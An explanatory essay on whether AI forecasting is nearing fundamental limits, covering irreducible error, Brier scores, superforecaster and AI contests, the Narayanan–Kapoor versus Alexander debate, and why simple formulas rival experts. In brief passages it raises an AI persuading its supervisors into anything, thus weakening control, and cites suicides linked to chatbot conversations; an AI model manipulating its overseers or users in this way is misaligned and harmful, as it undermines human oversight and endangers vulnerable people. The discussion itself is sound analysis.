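# Whether complex AI systems are reaching fundamental limits compared with human judgement and simpler methods

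## What does it mean to say that AI is hitting a limit?

The debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is reaching fundamental limits is about both how accurately anyone can predict complicated outcomes and how fast AI systems are still improving. Some researchers argue that chance limits how accurately anyone can forecast an election or predict how a child's life will turn out, and that skilled people and simple formulas already come close to that limit. If these researchers are right, a far more capable AI would predict such outcomes only slightly better. A separate argument is that each further gain in AI capability takes more computing power, data and money than the last.

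Suppose an AI system and an experienced human forecaster both study a US Senate race. The AI gives the Democrat an 80% chance of winning and the person gives 70%. The Democrat wins. The AI gave the actual result a higher probability, but that does not make 80% the better forecast, since a candidate with a 70% chance also wins most of the time. To conclude that the AI judged better than the person, or that no AI ever could, we would need to know how predictable the outcome was and how much a few results can show about whose judgement is better.

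### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI has hit a limit on questions like this one may be making the ceiling claim. A forecaster's information set is everything the forecaster knows or could look up in advance. It leaves out some of what decides the race, such as a scandal in the last week, so even the best possible forecast from it will sometimes be wrong. This remaining error is the irreducible error, and the accuracy it allows is the ceiling.

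The near-ceiling claim adds that people or simple methods already forecast about as well as the ceiling allows. The slowdown claim is that AI systems are gaining capability more slowly, or at a rising cost per gain.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. There is a limit to how accurately anyone can forecast a local election, but every forecaster may be far below it because nobody has read the voter files, even while AI is improving quickly. A pocket calculator does long division about as accurately as anything can, so a simple method has reached the limit, but that limit is perfect accuracy because chance plays no part. Progress could also become prohibitively expensive on tasks that don't involve chance and leave plenty of room for improvement, such as finding mathematical proofs.

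In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already near the limit there. They also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. Rapid AI progress is therefore evidence against their prediction only if it shows up in forecasting.

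The gap between a method's accuracy and the best attainable accuracy matters more in practice than the accuracy itself. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that an inaccurate method can have little room to improve if the best attainable accuracy is also low. Poor predictions therefore do not show that a better model would help.

### Where the error comes from

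Statisticians usually measure error by squaring the difference between the prediction and the outcome, because squared error can be split into separate parts. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues explain the split in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) by imagining groups of people who are identical on everything the forecaster has measured. People in the same group can still have different outcomes. The forecaster cannot tell them apart, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error for any of them is the group's average outcome.

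A prediction can then miss for two reasons. The person may differ from the group average, and the forecaster may have got the group average wrong. Averaged over everyone, this gives:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

The irreducible error is the variance of outcomes within the groups. Learning error is the squared distance between the forecaster's predictions and the true group averages, and it splits again:

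expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

The last two terms, bias and variance, describe how a method's predictions would behave if it learned many times over, each time from a different sample of past cases. Bias is the gap between its average prediction and the right answer. A pollster who undercounts rural voters every year has this problem, and a larger poll conducted the same way will not fix it. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their own average, which happens when a method fits chance patterns in its sample. More data reduces variance, and so does averaging several independent forecasts.

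Irreducible error stays the same whatever method is used. Lundberg and colleagues apply the split to any way of making predictions, whether by algorithm, human expertise or both. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) also concludes that no predictor, human or machine, can have an expected error below this floor.

The lowest achievable error changes when the task changes. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, insist that "irreducible" always means irreducible given a particular information set. They note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than at the one three elections away. This affects how to interpret a comparison between an AI and a person. If the AI wins because it read ten thousand local newspapers that the person could also have looked up, both faced the same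 limit and the person fell short of it. If only the AI had access to them, the two faced different limits, and the result is weak evidence about their judgement.

### How much a difference in judgement is worth

The Brier score is the usual measure of squared error for forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

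Good Judgment works with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The day before the November 2026 elections, they gave the Democrat in Ohio's Senate race an 85% chance of winning, according to *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026). The price on Polymarket, a market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, implied 74%. The Democrat won, so the superforecasters scored (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 on that race and Polymarket scored (0.74 − 1)² = 0.0676.

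Suppose the Democrat's true chance in the imaginary race, given everything anyone could have known, was 70%. Then the person's forecast was exactly right and the AI's was ten points too high.

| Forecast | Score if the Democrat wins (70% of the time) | Score if the Democrat loses (30% of the time) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives the general rule. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the irreducible error, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second is the error added by misjudging the chance, here 0.1² = 0.01. If a forecaster always says 80% in such races, that 0.01 is squared bias. A forecaster who says 60% half the time and 80% the other half is right on average but has the same 0.01 of added error, as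 variance.

A difference of ten percentage points might change how a campaign spends its money, and would certainly change how a gambler does. But it barely changes the score, because almost all of the 0.22 comes from randomness that also affects the perfect forecaster's score. The mistaken forecast even scores better whenever the Democrat wins, which is seven times out of ten. It scores worse overall only because it is penalized more heavily the other three times.

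Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also derive a formula for the sample size needed to detect the gap. With these numbers, it gives about 520 independent questions for an 80% chance of detection at the conventional 5% significance level. If the mistaken forecaster says 75% instead of 80%, the number rises to about 2,080.

Real comparisons are often far smaller. Good Judgment scored 16 Senate races, and the superforecasters averaged 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101. (Those figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call. A Republican win would have made them 0.108 and 0.130.) In 16 independent races like the imaginary one, the forecaster who wrongly says 80% would beat the perfect forecaster about a quarter of the time and tie another fifth of the time. Races on the same night are also not independent. The superforecasters gave the Democrats better odds than the market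 did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina, and the Democrats won all five, so one correct hunch about the national mood could account for much of the lead.

The same difficulty affects contests among AI systems. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, on 104 football matches. Their average scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and no model was reliably better than any other. These scores are on a wider scale than the one above because a match can also end in a draw. In forecasts made two hours before kick-off, the best model scored 0.497 and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. One would expect such close scores if both were at the ceiling, but also if both were based on the same team news and missed the same things.

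Because the Brier score squares errors, it can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose an AI's typical misjudgement of events with a 70% chance halves with each new version, from 20 percentage points to 10 and then to 5. Its expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.22 and then to 0.2125. The first halving improves the score by 0.03, the second by only 0.0075. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think progress was stopping, even though the error was still halving with each version and the gains were shrinking because there was less error left to remove.

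### Skill and calibration

A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. Before the 2026 elections, eight forecasters and markets put the Democrats' chance of winning the House of Representatives at between 84% and 98%. Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that their scores on that question ranged from 0.0003 to 0.026. These scores are far below the 0.21 that a perfect forecaster expects on an event with a 70% chance, but none of them shows remarkable insight.

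For this reason, forecasters compare a score with that of a baseline, a simple method such as copying the market price or always predicting the average frequency of such events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests language models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and compares them with a baseline that always predicts the base rate, the share of questions that end in "yes". The improvement over the baseline is called skill. A common formula for skill, borrowed from weather forecasting, is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's.

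The skill figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. By that formula, the superforecasters' score of 0.086 on the Senate races amounts to a skill of 66% against someone who says 50% every time, and 15% against Polymarket. Neither figure measures how far they were from the ceiling, because that would require knowing the true chance in each race. The imaginary example stipulated that chance, but nobody observes it in a real race.

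Forecasters can also be judged on calibration. They are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The superforecasters gave Annie Andrews, the Democrat in South Carolina, a 30% chance, and she won. One such win isn't evidence of poor calibration, but a pattern of their 30% candidates winning half their races would be.

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. If incumbents win 70% of a certain kind of race, a forecaster who says 70% for every race is perfectly calibrated and expects a Brier score of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster, who can tell that the incumbent's chance is 90% in half of the races and 50% in the other half, is also perfectly calibrated but expects a score of 0.17. Statisticians call the difference of 0.04 resolution, the ability to sort likely events from unlikely ones. *An intuitive rearranging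 of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the Brier score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes (0.21 here), minus resolution, plus a penalty for poor calibration.

Morris is slightly wrong to write that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0, because only forecasts of 0% or 100% that all prove correct can do that. The best possible score also depends on what the forecaster knows. In this example, it was 0.21 only for someone who could not tell the two kinds of race apart.

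### Which humans?

"Human judgement" can refer to groups of people whose accuracy differs by more than most of the gaps at issue. In early results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions, members of the public scored about 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096 (lower is better), according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov. An AI that scored 0.11 on the same questions would have beaten the public but lost to the superforecasters. Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Subject experts are a third group, and they may know a country's politics well without having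 a measured record of forecasting them.

The comparison also depends on whether forecasters are judged individually or as teams, because averaging forecasts reduces variance. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest between AI forecasting programs and ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for a strong record and clear reasoning. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten Pros as a team beat the ten best programs as a team by 0.26 points per question on the platform's own scale, a margin that luck could easily produce. When entrants were ranked individually, people took the top four places. The result also depends on which AI programs are included, since a team of all 274 finished about 12 points per question behind the Pros.

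Narayanan and Kapoor specify that they mean trained humans, particularly in teams, and especially with simple automated tools. They admit that it is unclear how much to allow for familiar human failings such as poor calibration. An AI could beat most experts without meeting their standard. The standard becomes almost impossible to meet if the tools include the AI itself. A person who can see the AI's forecast can copy it and get the same score, so the AI can score higher only when the person changes its forecast for the worse.

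## Why might human judgement already be close to the best possible?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about elections is the last step of a longer argument about where machines have an advantage over people. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay it runs roughly like this:

1. People's main weakness against machines is slowness. Machines far outperform them at tasks that need long chains of rapid calculation, such as chess, where a player teamed with a program can hardly do better than follow its moves.
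2. Few real-world tasks are like that. For those that are, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automated tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.
3. Many other tasks have high irreducible error, because chance affects the outcome.
4. On those tasks, people are already near the limit.
5. So AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at them.

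They name two such tasks. One is forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. The other is persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The condition about self-interest excludes much of the existing evidence on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study of dangerous AI capabilities in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, while others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without any AI urging them to, so a £20 donation is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into something dangerous.

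Besides the unsettled allowance for poor calibration in forecasters, the prediction includes an allowance for limited patience in persuaders. Poor calibration is easier to handle because the prediction already allows people to use simple tools. If someone's 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time, a spreadsheet can lower them. Limited patience is harder to handle. Suppose a chatbot wins someone over on the fortieth evening, long after any human persuader would have given up. It has outperformed people in a way that matters to the person it persuaded, but a defender of the prediction could attribute the result to patience and not count it.

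The argument also fits persuasion less well than forecasting, because a persuader tries to change an outcome rather than predict it. The closest equivalent to a limit on persuasion would be the largest share of people that any message could persuade to act. That share depends mostly on how firmly people hold to their interests, and the mathematics of forecast error doesn't help estimate it.

### Why more computing power might not help

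In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor assert that people are near the limit but hardly argue for it. They gave a reason later in 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that forecasting involves fairly simple calculations, unlike chess, where huge amounts of computation can give AI a decisive advantage in speed. In their view, training and better data can greatly improve forecasts, but because the calculations are simple, a well-trained team with simple tools can get almost all the accuracy that the data allow.

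If each side in a chess game has about 30 legal moves per turn, a player looking six moves ahead, three for each side, faces about 30⁶ possible sequences, or 729 million. A machine that can examine more of them than a person can has an advantage.

Suppose a candidate leads by 3 percentage points in the polling average, and polling averages in that kind of race typically miss the final margin by 5 points (one standard deviation). If the misses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the lead is 3/5 = 0.6 standard deviations, which gives the candidate about a 73% chance of winning. A phone can do this calculation, and more computing power would not change the result. With better polls that typically missed by 3 points, the same lead would mean an 84% chance, and the best expected Brier score would fall from 0.20 to 0.13.

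This defence is weakest on the work that comes before the sum. Somebody has to decide how far to trust the 3-point lead and how large the typical miss is, and doing that well may take a lot of reading, which an AI can do faster than a person. In July 2026, for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecasting program from a company called FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. In five minutes, for $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources, more than a person could read in that time. It is less clear how much the reading helped, since a human superforecaster gave him a range of 5% to 10%.

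### A game of luck can still have bad players

People can do a task badly even when chance causes most of their error. For example, two players might be asked for the probability that the next card dealt from a shuffled pack will be red, when nine of the twelve remaining cards are red. A player who has kept count says 75% and has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, all of it irreducible. A player who saw the same cards but lost count says 50% and has an expected score of 0.25. Three-quarters of the second player's expected error is due to chance, but that player could eliminate the other quarter by keeping count.

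People who forecast wars and elections could be close to the best possible score or well short of it. If trained teams average an error score of 0.20 on some set of questions, the error that no forecaster could remove might be 0.19 or 0.12, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The claim that human judgement is near its limit therefore needs more support than evidence that the world is hard to predict.

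### Sunstein's argument from missing data

Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion about limits in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), which lists events that neither AI nor people could have predicted. Nobody in 2006 could have known that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, and nobody in 2005 could have known that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. Sunstein attributes these failures to a lack of data, rather than to chance as Narayanan and Kapoor do for unavoidable error, because such outcomes depend on an enormous number of factors and on how people influence one another.

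Sunstein's title alludes to the socialist calculation debate, a twentieth-century dispute over whether central planners could gather enough information to run an economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that they could not, and Sunstein thinks AI faces much the same problem.

One example, from a talk described in Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, is the singer Connie Converse, who disappeared in 1974 after a career that almost nobody noticed. In 2023 a New York radio station happened to play one of her songs, which led a student to track down her brother. A reissue of her music followed, then a newspaper article and a book. To forecast her fame, someone would have had to know who would be listening to the radio that day.

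According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein accepts that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events. He also accepts that a powerful AI with rich data might give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome, and that the range might narrow as AI improves. But he insists that for some problems the range will never narrow by much.

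A forecaster who can't gather more information can't reduce the remaining error, whether it comes from chance or from missing facts. The difference matters when someone can collect those facts. Sunstein says that the enthusiasm for Obama was hard to foresee because it was inside people's heads. People now type a good deal of what they think into chatbots. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, puts ChatGPT's traffic at a few hundred million conversations a day and raises the question of how efficiently an AI would have to learn to extract something useful from them. If an AI could do so, whoever held the conversations would have a higher limit on forecasting accuracy than everyone else.

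Obama, Swift and Converse were also long shots that succeeded. A forecaster who gave Obama a 5% chance in 2006 did not predict his victory in the usual sense, but may have judged his chances perfectly. A list of famous surprises is not enough to determine whether the evidence available in 2006 justified a higher figure, so it does not show that AI could not have done better.

Even if prediction has a limit, people may not be near it, and Sunstein doesn't think they always are. Whether a defendant will commit another crime surely depends on chance and on other people too, but Harvard Law School reports that in the same talk he said algorithms are much better than judges at deciding whom to release on bail. He cited a finding that only 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm.

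### Is there such a thing as the human level?

Alexander wrote the reply for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. He accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to expect that limit to fall at the human level. He also doubts that there is a single human level. The best forecaster in a village of a hundred people will probably lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world.

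The history of forecasting adds to his doubts. In the AI Futures Project essay, he suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the upper limit at professional pundits if they had been writing in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. Each guess would have been too low. Evolution also gives no reason to expect a limit at the human level, since our ancestors on the African savanna did not survive by making accurate probability forecasts.

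Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that he had misread them. They use "human ability" to mean what people can do with training and tools, including AI, rather than what evolution gave them. They also think irreducible error can fall over time, because better polls reduce it. AI may help people forecast better, so progress in AI can improve human performance as well as AI performance.

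This answers the point about the savanna but not the one about history. A commenter on Alexander's essay gave a better answer to the second point, noting that athletes also keep breaking records, but by smaller and smaller margins. If one generation takes 4 seconds off the mile record and each later generation takes off half as much as the one before, all the generations together will never take off more than 8 seconds. A long run of broken records is therefore compatible with a limit just ahead. For this answer to apply to forecasting, someone would have to show that the gains from pundits to superforecasters to teams have been shrinking similarly.

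Alexander is less certain than his examples suggest. He concedes in a footnote to the AI Futures Project essay that the limits of forecasting could be anywhere, including exactly at the current human level. He objects that Narayanan and Kapoor have given little evidence either way.

By July 2026 he thought the best AI forecasters and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had thought about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting longer than any of their others, without finding a decisive refutation. He now treats it as a test. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI goes far beyond that level, people should expect the same in other skills. He expects to have a good idea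 of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

The first half of this test would prove less than Alexander suggests. If AI stopped improving at election forecasts because election results depend partly on luck, that would be no reason to expect it to stop improving at mathematics, where the correctness of a proof does not depend on luck.

An AI might also beat the best human teams by only a small margin, and the verdict would then depend on what counts as "meaningfully". Suppose its Brier score was better by 0.005 over a very large number of questions, using the same information. Because the score squares errors, the people's probabilities would typically have to be off by 7 percentage points or more (the square root of 0.005 is about 0.07), even though the difference in scores looks negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to say in advance whether a margin of that size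 counts.

### The comparison with chess

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues against Narayanan and Kapoor by citing a similar debate in chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch a year later. He went on to promote "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and argued until at least 2017 that centaurs beat the strongest computers, although according to the essay the human partner had stopped being useful around 2013.

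Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that it isn't useful to call an AI more intelligent than a person who is using it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats this view as a repeat of the centaur argument and objects that it is roughly true by definition, since every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it.

That criticism of the general statement is fair, but it does not apply to the forecasting prediction when people have only simple tools, because an AI could beat them and prove the prediction wrong. When people have the AI and could simply copy it, chess suggests that a better test is whether the team does better than the AI alone.

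Computers were able to surpass people by so much in chess partly because both players see the whole board and there are no dice, so chance did not limit how well the game could be played. The history of chess does show that experts can badly misjudge how much room for improvement remains. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who says forecasters have almost none, but it doesn't show how much they have.

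The same essay gives two stronger examples against the first half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. By its figures, people reached about 40% accuracy at predicting the shapes of proteins, while Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI systems are also producing new proofs for problems that people had worked on for years. Slow calculation was not the main obstacle in either case, so machines can far outperform people on more kinds of task than the comparison with chess suggests. But chance affects elections far more than it affects the shape of a protein or the validity of a proof, so people can be close to the best possible accuracy at predicting elections even if they are far from the limit on the other two tasks.

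The essay's broader point is that people cannot tell how random the world is from their own limited understanding of it. That seems right, but if so, nobody knows that AI has a lot of room to improve either.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also presents both predictions as already failing. On forecasting, it points out that language models have passed the median member of the public and, on one projection, will match superforecasters by mid-2027. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not beat trained teams, and matching individual superforecasters would not contradict that. On persuasion, the paper cites a study in which GPT-4 won most debates against people, though losing a debate does the loser no harm. It also cites suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. These cases come much closer to meeting the condition about self-interest, but they provide no comparison between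 AI and human persuaders.

### Where Narayanan and Kapoor stand now

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. All five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best people on every benchmark the leading companies were then citing. Narayanan and Kapoor added that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks. This is compatible with their near-ceiling claim, because a machine can take over a task by doing it as well as people do and more cheaply. The two also regard benchmarks as a poor guide to real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

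In Asterisk, they also agree that their wider view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. The statement defines this as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Losing to AI at election forecasting would count much less against the normal-technology view.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but society to change more slowly, because people and organizations take time to adapt. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. Their argument about slow social change would hold even if an AI beat every human team at forecasting elections.

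Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety depend more on the two predictions. In the original essay, they argued that AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people using AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. An AI that could talk its supervisors into anything would seriously weaken that argument.

By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were also emphasizing another shortcoming of AI, a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Better systems might fix this shortcoming, but no system can remove irreducible error. The gap between easily checked and open-ended tasks also makes forecasting an odd place to expect people to keep an advantage over AI, because an election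 forecast, unlike a research paper, eventually gets an indisputable score.

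## Why do simple rules so often match experts and complex models?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people using simple tools, and the tools may matter more than the training. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts with simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did better.

### Formulas against experts

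In a typical study of this kind, an expert and a formula each make predictions about people from the same facts, such as test scores, and the researcher compares the predictions with what happened. The formula is usually a weighted sum, which multiplies each fact by a number and adds up the results. Twenty-five years after Meehl's book, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that he could find no study in which experts had beaten a statistical formula that used the same information.

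Later reviews were slightly more favourable to experts. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas and other fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe fixed procedures as almost always equal or superior to expert judgement across 136 studies.

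Dawes showed that the weights in a formula hardly needed to be right. The psychology department at the University of Oregon had admitted 111 graduate students, and its faculty later rated how well they were doing. A formula with fitted weights on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 with those ratings (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could compare the two for only 23 students. When he put the three measures on a common scale and weighted them equally, the formula's correlation rose to 0.48. He called such formulas "improper" because nobody had fitted the weights to the outcomes.

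| Outcome | Cases | Facts per case | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The people who predicted first-year grades were other graduate students, but those who judged psychosis were 29 clinical psychologists. Five of the psychologists did better than the formula with equal weights, and none did better than the one with fitted weights.

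Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and measuring what matters but bad at combining those measurements. In one study he describes, doctors scored several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' own scores did predict survival.

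People are also inconsistent. Researchers can fit a formula to an expert's judgements, rather than to the outcomes, and then use the formula in the expert's place. For 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists, the formula made better diagnoses than the psychologist it was fitted to. It applies the same weights to every patient, whereas a person may take a test result seriously in the morning and dismiss it in the afternoon. Dawes and a colleague then tried random weights, keeping only the correct sign for each, and on average these did about as well as the fitted formulas. Most of the benefit seems to come from being consistent and knowing whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction.

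These results count against human judgement at least as much as against complex models. If a weighted sum predicts better than a clinician from the same test scores, the clinician was not predicting as accurately as those scores allow. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is consistent with this evidence only because it allows for people using the weighted sum.

A formula can predict better than experts and still predict poorly. A university dean told Dawes that a correlation of 0.4 was no great improvement on 0.2, since "twice nothing is nothing". A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variance in the outcome. Dawes replied in 1976 that the dean was assuming someone could predict the other 84%, which Dawes doubted because luck and early breaks shape careers. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that there is a limit to how accurate predictions can be, but neither they nor Dawes had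 measured it.

### What it costs to estimate a weight

Equal weights can beat weights fitted to data, even though they discard information. Suppose an admissions officer wants to predict students' final marks from an entrance test and their school grades, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible forecast is 0.6 × test + 0.4 × grades, and the irreducible error is 1. The officer doesn't know the right weights and uses 0.5 for both, so each is off by 0.1. If test scores and grades are unrelated, this adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the expected squared error, all of it squared bias.

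The officer could instead estimate the two weights from past students, which removes the bias but adds variance. The added error is roughly the number of weights times the irreducible error, divided by the number of past students. With 20 students, it is 2/20 = 0.10, five times the error that equal weights add. The two methods add the same error at about 100 students.

Equal weights predict better when students who do well on the test usually have good grades too. For a student who did equally well on both, the errors from putting too little weight on the test and too much on grades almost cancel out. With a correlation of 0.8 between test and grades, the error from using equal weights falls to 0.1² × (2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.004. Estimating the weights adds as much error as before, so the officer now needs data on about 500 past students for estimated weights to predict as well as equal weights.

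Expected squared error, including the irreducible 1:

| Past students | Fitted weights | Equal weights, test and grades unrelated | Equal weights, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.100 | 1.020 | 1.004 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.020 | 1.004 |
| 500 | 1.004 | 1.020 | 1.004 |
| 5,000 | 1.0004 | 1.020 | 1.004 |

With 5,000 past students, the fitted weights are better in both cases, but they reduce the expected error by less than 2%. Nearly all of the error is irreducible, so better weights can do little to reduce it. On a task this noisy, a simple method and a sophisticated one will look about equally good in most studies, whichever is better.

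Dawes uses the term "flat maximum" for the fact that weights near the best ones give almost the same forecasts. Even quite different weights can give similar forecasts. An officer who counts the test double and one who counts grades double seem to have opposite policies, but their forecasts correlate at 0.80 when test scores and grades are uncorrelated, and at 0.98 when test scores and grades correlate at 0.8. As a rule of thumb, Dawes suggests that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights. The psychiatric data had 78 cases per predictor and the Illinois data had 9, which fits the pattern in his results.

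Equal weights work only if somebody has chosen sensible variables. If grades were useless and the best forecast was the test score alone, weights of 0.5 would add 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the error, and estimated weights would be more accurate after a handful of students. One of Dawes's formulas predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. The skill was in choosing those two variables, since the arithmetic is trivial. In a sample of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, while only 2 of the 30 happy ones did.

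### Splitting the money equally

Investors face the same problem with many more numbers to estimate. With the standard mean-variance method, an investor divides money among assets to get the best trade-off between return and risk. This requires estimating every asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets that makes 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 estimates, while an investor who puts the same amount into each asset needs none.

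DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 portfolio selection models with the simple rule of splitting money equally among the assets. Across seven datasets, no model was consistently better than the equal split. They calculated that the mean-variance method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of past returns to outperform it with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. The calculation also assumes that markets behave the same way throughout that period.

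Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, using data up to 2023 that include the 2008 crash and the pandemic. They measured results by the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the portfolio's volatility. For a set of US industries, the mean-variance method scored 0.55 when they chose the weights with hindsight. When they chose each month's weights using only the previous ten years of data, it scored 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the equal split.

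The equal split does not always do best. On a set of portfolios grouped mainly by company size and value, the mean-variance method scored 0.42 and the equal split 0.19. Gelmini and Uberti found more cases like this than the original study, which they attribute to more volatile markets. No method did best on every dataset, so an investor would have had to know in advance where to trust the more complicated one.

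### Patterns that stop working

More data cannot make a model accurate if the patterns in that data stop holding. In *Psychological AI*, psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2023) argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, such as chess. He argues that heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information, often do as well or better when things can change unexpectedly.

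His main example is Google Flu Trends, a program that used Google searches to estimate how many people were visiting doctors with flu. Engineers sifted 50 million queries to find 45 useful variables and trained the program on data from 2003 to 2007. When swine flu arrived out of season in spring 2009, the program underestimated flu visits for months. The engineers then increased the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and Google eventually closed it.

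Gigerenzer describes a much simpler rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. Between 2007 and 2015 it was off by 9% on average, while Google's program was off by 20%. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because official counts appear a week or two late and a forecaster at the time might not have had last week's figure. The rule also becomes less accurate when predicting further ahead. In another test, none of four statistical and machine-learning models beat it at one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three or four.

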